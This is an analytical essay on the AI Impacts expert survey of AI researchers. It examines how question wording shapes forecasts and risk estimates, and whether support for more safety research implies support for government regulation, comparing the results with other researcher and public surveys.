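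Asking for years instead of probabilities has a smaller but equally persistent effect. In 2022, respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI 29 years away in one version of the question and 46 years away in the other, and the 17-year gap was the same in 2023. That gap is larger than the 13-year drop in the combined forecast between the two surveys, but the wording doesn't explain the drop, since the forecast moved earlier in both versions.

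Respondents also gave a median of 10% when AI Impacts asked about extinction or severe disempowerment caused by humans losing control of AI, but 5% when it asked about the same outcome from AI advances in general. This is illogical, because the general question includes the narrower one. The medians exaggerate the difference because, as Mowshowitz points out, people tend to answer in round numbers and almost nobody says 7%. In 2023, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more on the narrower question and 47% did on the general one, which was enough to move the median from 10% to 5%.

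The most extreme example comes from another survey, in which Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI. Some of them first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X." Their estimates were nearly a million times lower. If AI researchers reacted as strongly, a 5% estimate would become about 1 in 20 million.

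Grace doubts that they would. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she says she knows of only one study that has found the effect, and that someone who means 0.0001% would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. Many respondents also gave answers well above 10%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny number. These points are reasonable, but AI Impacts hasn't tried the lightning version on its own respondents, so we don't know how they would react.

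### Which effects could carry over to opinions

The safety-priority and pace questions don't ask for dates or probabilities, so the difference between supplying years and supplying probabilities can't directly affect them, and neither can confusion about very small percentages. Dietterich's objection that respondents had to assume HLMI would be built doesn't apply either, since neither question included that assumption.

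The wording of the forecasting questions could still affect answers about pace indirectly. Mowshowitz argues that it makes sense to oppose a slowdown over the next five years if HLMI is decades away, and to support one if it might arrive within ten years. A respondent whom the wording had just led toward a later date might then be more comfortable with rapid progress. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so comparing the two groups' answers on pace would be a simple test of this.

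Asking about tasks and asking about occupations produced very different answers, even though the two descriptions seem to mean nearly the same thing. Answers about "AI safety research" could be just as sensitive to wording. AI Impacts tested one change, adding an example about bias, and found no effect. It also interviewed people as they worked through draft questions aloud, which should have caught outright misunderstandings. But a clear question can still encourage a particular answer, and few people like to say that safety deserves less attention.

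The surrounding questions may also affect the answers. Dietterich complains that the survey concentrates on how much to worry about AI, and someone who has just rated eleven frightening scenarios might be more likely to want more safety research. About half of the respondents rated those scenarios, so if the ratings came first and had this effect, support for safety research should be higher in that half.

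O'Donovan and colleagues object to the survey's whole approach, which treats researchers as forecasters and leaves little room for them to describe their own concerns. Their survey used an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. This doesn't contradict AI Impacts' results, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation. But it does show that researchers' answers can look very different when the question doesn't suggest a topic. AI Impacts named safety research and asked whether it should have more priority. If it had asked an open-ended question about what society should do about AI, far fewer than 70% might have mentioned safety research.

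## Whether the answers show support for government regulation

The ESPAI results contain no direct evidence on whether AI researchers want governments to regulate AI. The 2016 and 2022 questionnaires have no questions about laws, licensing, liability or a regulator, and Grace and colleagues describe none in the 2023 wave. Anyone who cites the survey in favor of regulation is inferring from answers to questions on other topics.

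### What the questionnaires contain

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* and its 2022 questionnaire contain no questions about government regulation. The 2016 survey has seven parts, which cover forecasts, the effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the causes of AI progress, safety and the respondent's background. The 2022 survey has the same parts and adds questions on extinction.

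The nearest thing to regulation in the questions is one of the four examples of AI safety research, "Policy research about how to maximize the public benefits of AI." Studying policies is different from adopting them, and good policy research might conclude that a proposed law would do more harm than good. Another question concerns research funding, which governments partly control, but respondents only estimate how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half as much funding.

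AI Impacts says almost all of the 2023 questions were identical to the earlier ones. The additions that Grace and colleagues describe deal with pace, harmful scenarios, extinction within a century, the traits of AI systems in 2043 and whether systems in 2028 will be able to explain their decisions. Regulation was being actively debated at the time, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI six days after the survey closed. The 2024 wave may have included a question about regulation, but AI Impacts' short summary covers only expectations about AI progress and its effects.

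In 2016, roughly one in ten respondents could have raised regulation in an optional box that asked which considerations had mattered to their answer on safety research. Since 167 people answered the safety research question, about 17 would have seen the box, too few to measure support for regulation.

### From more research to binding rules

Binding regulation means legal duties on AI developers that a government can enforce. Getting there from "society should prioritize AI safety research more" takes four further premises:

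1. The government should act, rather than leaving the work to companies, universities or charities.
2. It should impose legal duties, rather than pay for research.
3. The benefits of those duties would be worth their costs.
4. The regulators who write and enforce the rules would be competent.

The question about safety research refers only to "society" and mentions no costs. Inferring support for legal duties from support for research is an especially large jump, because a government can simply pay for research. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers how government funding for AI should change, respondents were much more enthusiastic about healthcare and education than about military uses. Researchers are used to thinking of the government as a funder, and many who want more safety research may have had grants in mind.

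Some researchers also doubt that regulators would do a good job. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open question about what worried them most, about 4% of the answers were about regulation, a category that covers both too much and too little of it. One respondent feared "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions." Many ESPAI respondents might sympathize, since 55% of those asked in 2023 thought that public concern about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings.

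Even if each of the four premises is popular, support for regulation could be much lower. Suppose that four in five of the 70% who wanted more safety research accept any given premise. If accepting one has no bearing on accepting another, 41% of that group (0.8⁴) accept all four, which is 29% of all respondents. If the same people accept all four, the figure is 56% of all respondents. The four-in-five share is hypothetical, but the example shows that a large majority for more safety research is compatible with either a majority or a minority for regulation.

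Two researchers could both answer that society should prioritize safety research "much more" and still disagree completely about regulation. One might test language models for dangerous abilities and think companies release them before anyone knows what they can do. She might want the government to require a license for training the largest models, and more safety research so that the licensing body has better tests. The other might study interpretability at a university and want public grants for his field. He might want more research instead of licensing, because he thinks reliable tests don't exist yet and large companies could handle the paperwork more easily than his group could.

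Conversely, a researcher who thinks safety research already gets enough attention might still want strict laws against deepfakes, because they think the harm is well understood and only enforcement is missing. Support for regulation could therefore be higher than 70% without the survey showing it.

### What the pace question leaves out

AI Impacts asked which pace of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic, so the 35% who chose slower progress would not necessarily support a law to slow AI down. A researcher might choose "somewhat slower" but oppose every proposed law because it would give officials too much power over science. Another might choose "much faster" and favor strict liability, reasoning that companies that have to pay for the damage they cause will build safer products, which the public will adopt sooner.

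The question also differs from a choice about a real law because it assumes that all projects change speed together. Someone could answer "somewhat slower" and support a treaty, yet oppose a national law that would slow only their own country.

A law can also affect developers within one country very differently. A reporting requirement that would stop a small start-up may barely affect a company with a large legal department, and a rule about training new models does not affect models people have already downloaded. Someone's view of a particular law may depend more on such details than on how fast they want the field to move.

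### Why concern about harms might still point to regulation

The survey does offer some indirect support for the idea that researchers want rules. In 2023, large majorities thought the following deserved substantial or extreme concern: false information (86%), manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers controlling their populations (73%), and inequality (71%). More than 30% of respondents had that level of concern about every scenario in the survey.

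Safety research alone can't solve several of these problems. A dictator could still use a perfectly reliable model to monitor dissidents, and the model could still concentrate wealth in its owners' hands. The usual remedies for crime, monopoly and inequality are laws and taxes, so a researcher who takes these dangers seriously has a reason to want the government involved.

The more extreme risks add to the case. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave HLMI at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and governments license drugs and aircraft over far smaller dangers. Most respondents (61%) also thought it unlikely or very unlikely that, by 2028, users of typical leading systems would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. It would be a little odd to believe all this and want no enforceable rules at all, unless one thought the rules would fail or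 make matters worse.

Some respondents may be wary of government regulation. One of their most common concerns is about authoritarian rulers, and a researcher who shares it may hesitate to give any state more control over AI. Someone concerned about false information may also fear censorship. Respondents may also worry that regulation would put AI's benefits at risk, since 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

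Researchers who are concerned about AI don't always support more safety research. If 86% were seriously concerned about false information and 70% wanted safety research to have more priority, then at least 16% were concerned but didn't want more priority for it, give or take about 3 points for sampling error. Regulation is a further step, so even fewer of the concerned researchers might support it.

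People who worry about AI may also differ on whom a law should bind. Nearly a quarter of the answers to O'Donovan and colleagues' open question mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Someone with these worries might prefer tougher penalties for fraudsters who use AI over new duties for the companies that build it.

A better survey could test the link by asking the same researchers about their concerns and about a specific rule, such as a license for training the most capable models. It should say who would enforce the rule and what it would cost. If a is the share of support for the rule among the 70% who want more safety research, and b is the share among everyone else, total support is:

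R = 0.7a + 0.3b

For the rule to reach a majority, about 63% of respondents who want more safety research would have to back it if 20% of the others did. If both groups backed it at the same rate, knowing that someone wants more safety research would not help predict their view of the rule. AI Impacts already assigns different wordings at random, so it could also check whether support falls when the question mentions costs.

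### Surveys that came closer to the question

Other surveys have asked researchers about trust, responsibility and regulation. The oldest useful one, from 2019, is reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of computer science professors by the polling firm Generation Lab. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, compares experts with the public. Sandle reported the newest result in November 2026.

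| Survey | Respondents | Topic | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Lab, 2023 | 216 computer science professors | Where "we will land with AI in the end" | 72% optimistic, 17% pessimistic | Whether any policy is needed |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 authors from two leading conferences | Trust in organizations | High trust in international organizations | What powers they should have |
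| Sandle, 2026 | AI researchers | Frontier AI development | More than half favored slowing or stopping it | Who would do so, and how |
| McClain and colleagues, 2025 | 1,013 AI experts | Government regulation | Experts, like the public, worried about too little | Which rules, and at what cost |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | Responsibility of AI's creators | Two thirds said creators should answer for real-world impacts | Whether this means legal liability |
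| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | The same | Training data | 47% in academia and 43% in industry would require creators' explicit permission | Who would enforce it |

The rows are ordered roughly from general attitudes to specific rules. Optimism is compatible with almost any policy, since some of the professors may have been optimistic because they expected good regulation. Trust in international organizations is more relevant, but Zhang and colleagues' early examples of international governance are the principles adopted by the OECD and the G20 in 2019, which are not legally binding.

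The Pew result is the best evidence here that people with AI expertise want more regulation, because Pew asked about regulation directly. However, Pew's experts were not the same group as the conference authors ESPAI surveyed, and people who worry about too little regulation don't necessarily support any particular rule. Someone could want tighter limits on facial recognition and still oppose licenses for training models.

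O'Donovan and colleagues also found that almost all researchers thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people, a view that women held more strongly than men. A person could agree with this and still want regulators to have very little power, because it concerns how they should do their work. Holding creators responsible could likewise mean lawsuits, professional standards or just public blame. The survey team's earlier report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), found that researchers and the public disagree about who should be responsible for using AI safely.

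Researchers came closest to backing a specific binding rule on the question of training data. Only one in four thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images, and more than 65% wanted either explicit permission or a way for creators to opt out. In a British public survey, 37% chose explicit permission, but 25% answered "don't know," compared with 5% of researchers. Excluding those answers, the public and researchers hardly differ, with about 49% of the public, 49% of academics and 45% of industry researchers choosing explicit permission.

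This rule has little to do with safety research as AI Impacts defines it, and support for it may not extend to other rules. Most of the same researchers wanted advanced AI models to be open source, although the survey didn't define "open source". A law restricting who could obtain a powerful model would conflict with that preference. Researchers might strongly favor some regulations and strongly oppose others, so even majority support for regulation in general would be weak evidence of support for a particular bill.

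Sandle reports a preference for slowing or stopping frontier development, which is closer to a policy position than anything in the published ESPAI results. But a slowdown could come from a law, a treaty or an agreement among the companies, and researchers who favor one of these may reject another.

### The survey in public debate

Journalists and advocates have used ESPAI in arguments that go beyond its questions. AI Impacts' list of coverage of the 2022 wave includes the Bloomberg column on regulating AI and the Vox article on slowing it down, but that wave did not ask about regulation or how fast researchers wanted AI to progress. Writers can reasonably cite researchers' estimates of extinction risk as a reason to consider either policy, but not as evidence that researchers support it.

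Retellings can also overstate the degree of consensus. Grace and colleagues' abstract describes "broad agreement" that safety research should have more priority, which is a fair description of 70%. In TIME's *Katja Grace*, Pillay went further with "all agree." The literal claim is hard to test, because someone who answers "about the same" may think safety research is already a priority and should stay one. But a reader would probably take it to mean that nobody was satisfied with the current level. Pillay also wrote that researchers' date for a 10% chance of machines outperforming humans at almost every task had moved a decade earlier since the previous survey. That date had moved two years earlier, from 2029 to 2027, while the date for a 50% chance had moved 13 years earlier.

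The 70% figure is most relevant to lawmakers' decisions about research budgets. A lawmaker could reasonably cite it to support public grants for interpretability or testing methods. In a debate about licensing, it shows only that many researchers think the risks deserve more study, which both supporters and opponents of licensing can accept.

Critics of ESPAI have policy aims too. O'Donovan and colleagues (2026) argue that policymakers should work with researchers on harms that already concern the public, rather than speculate about future risks. They support this by pointing out that few researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. But this reasoning also relies on researchers' worries to decide what governments should do, and the problem that worries researchers most may not be the one that most needs a law.
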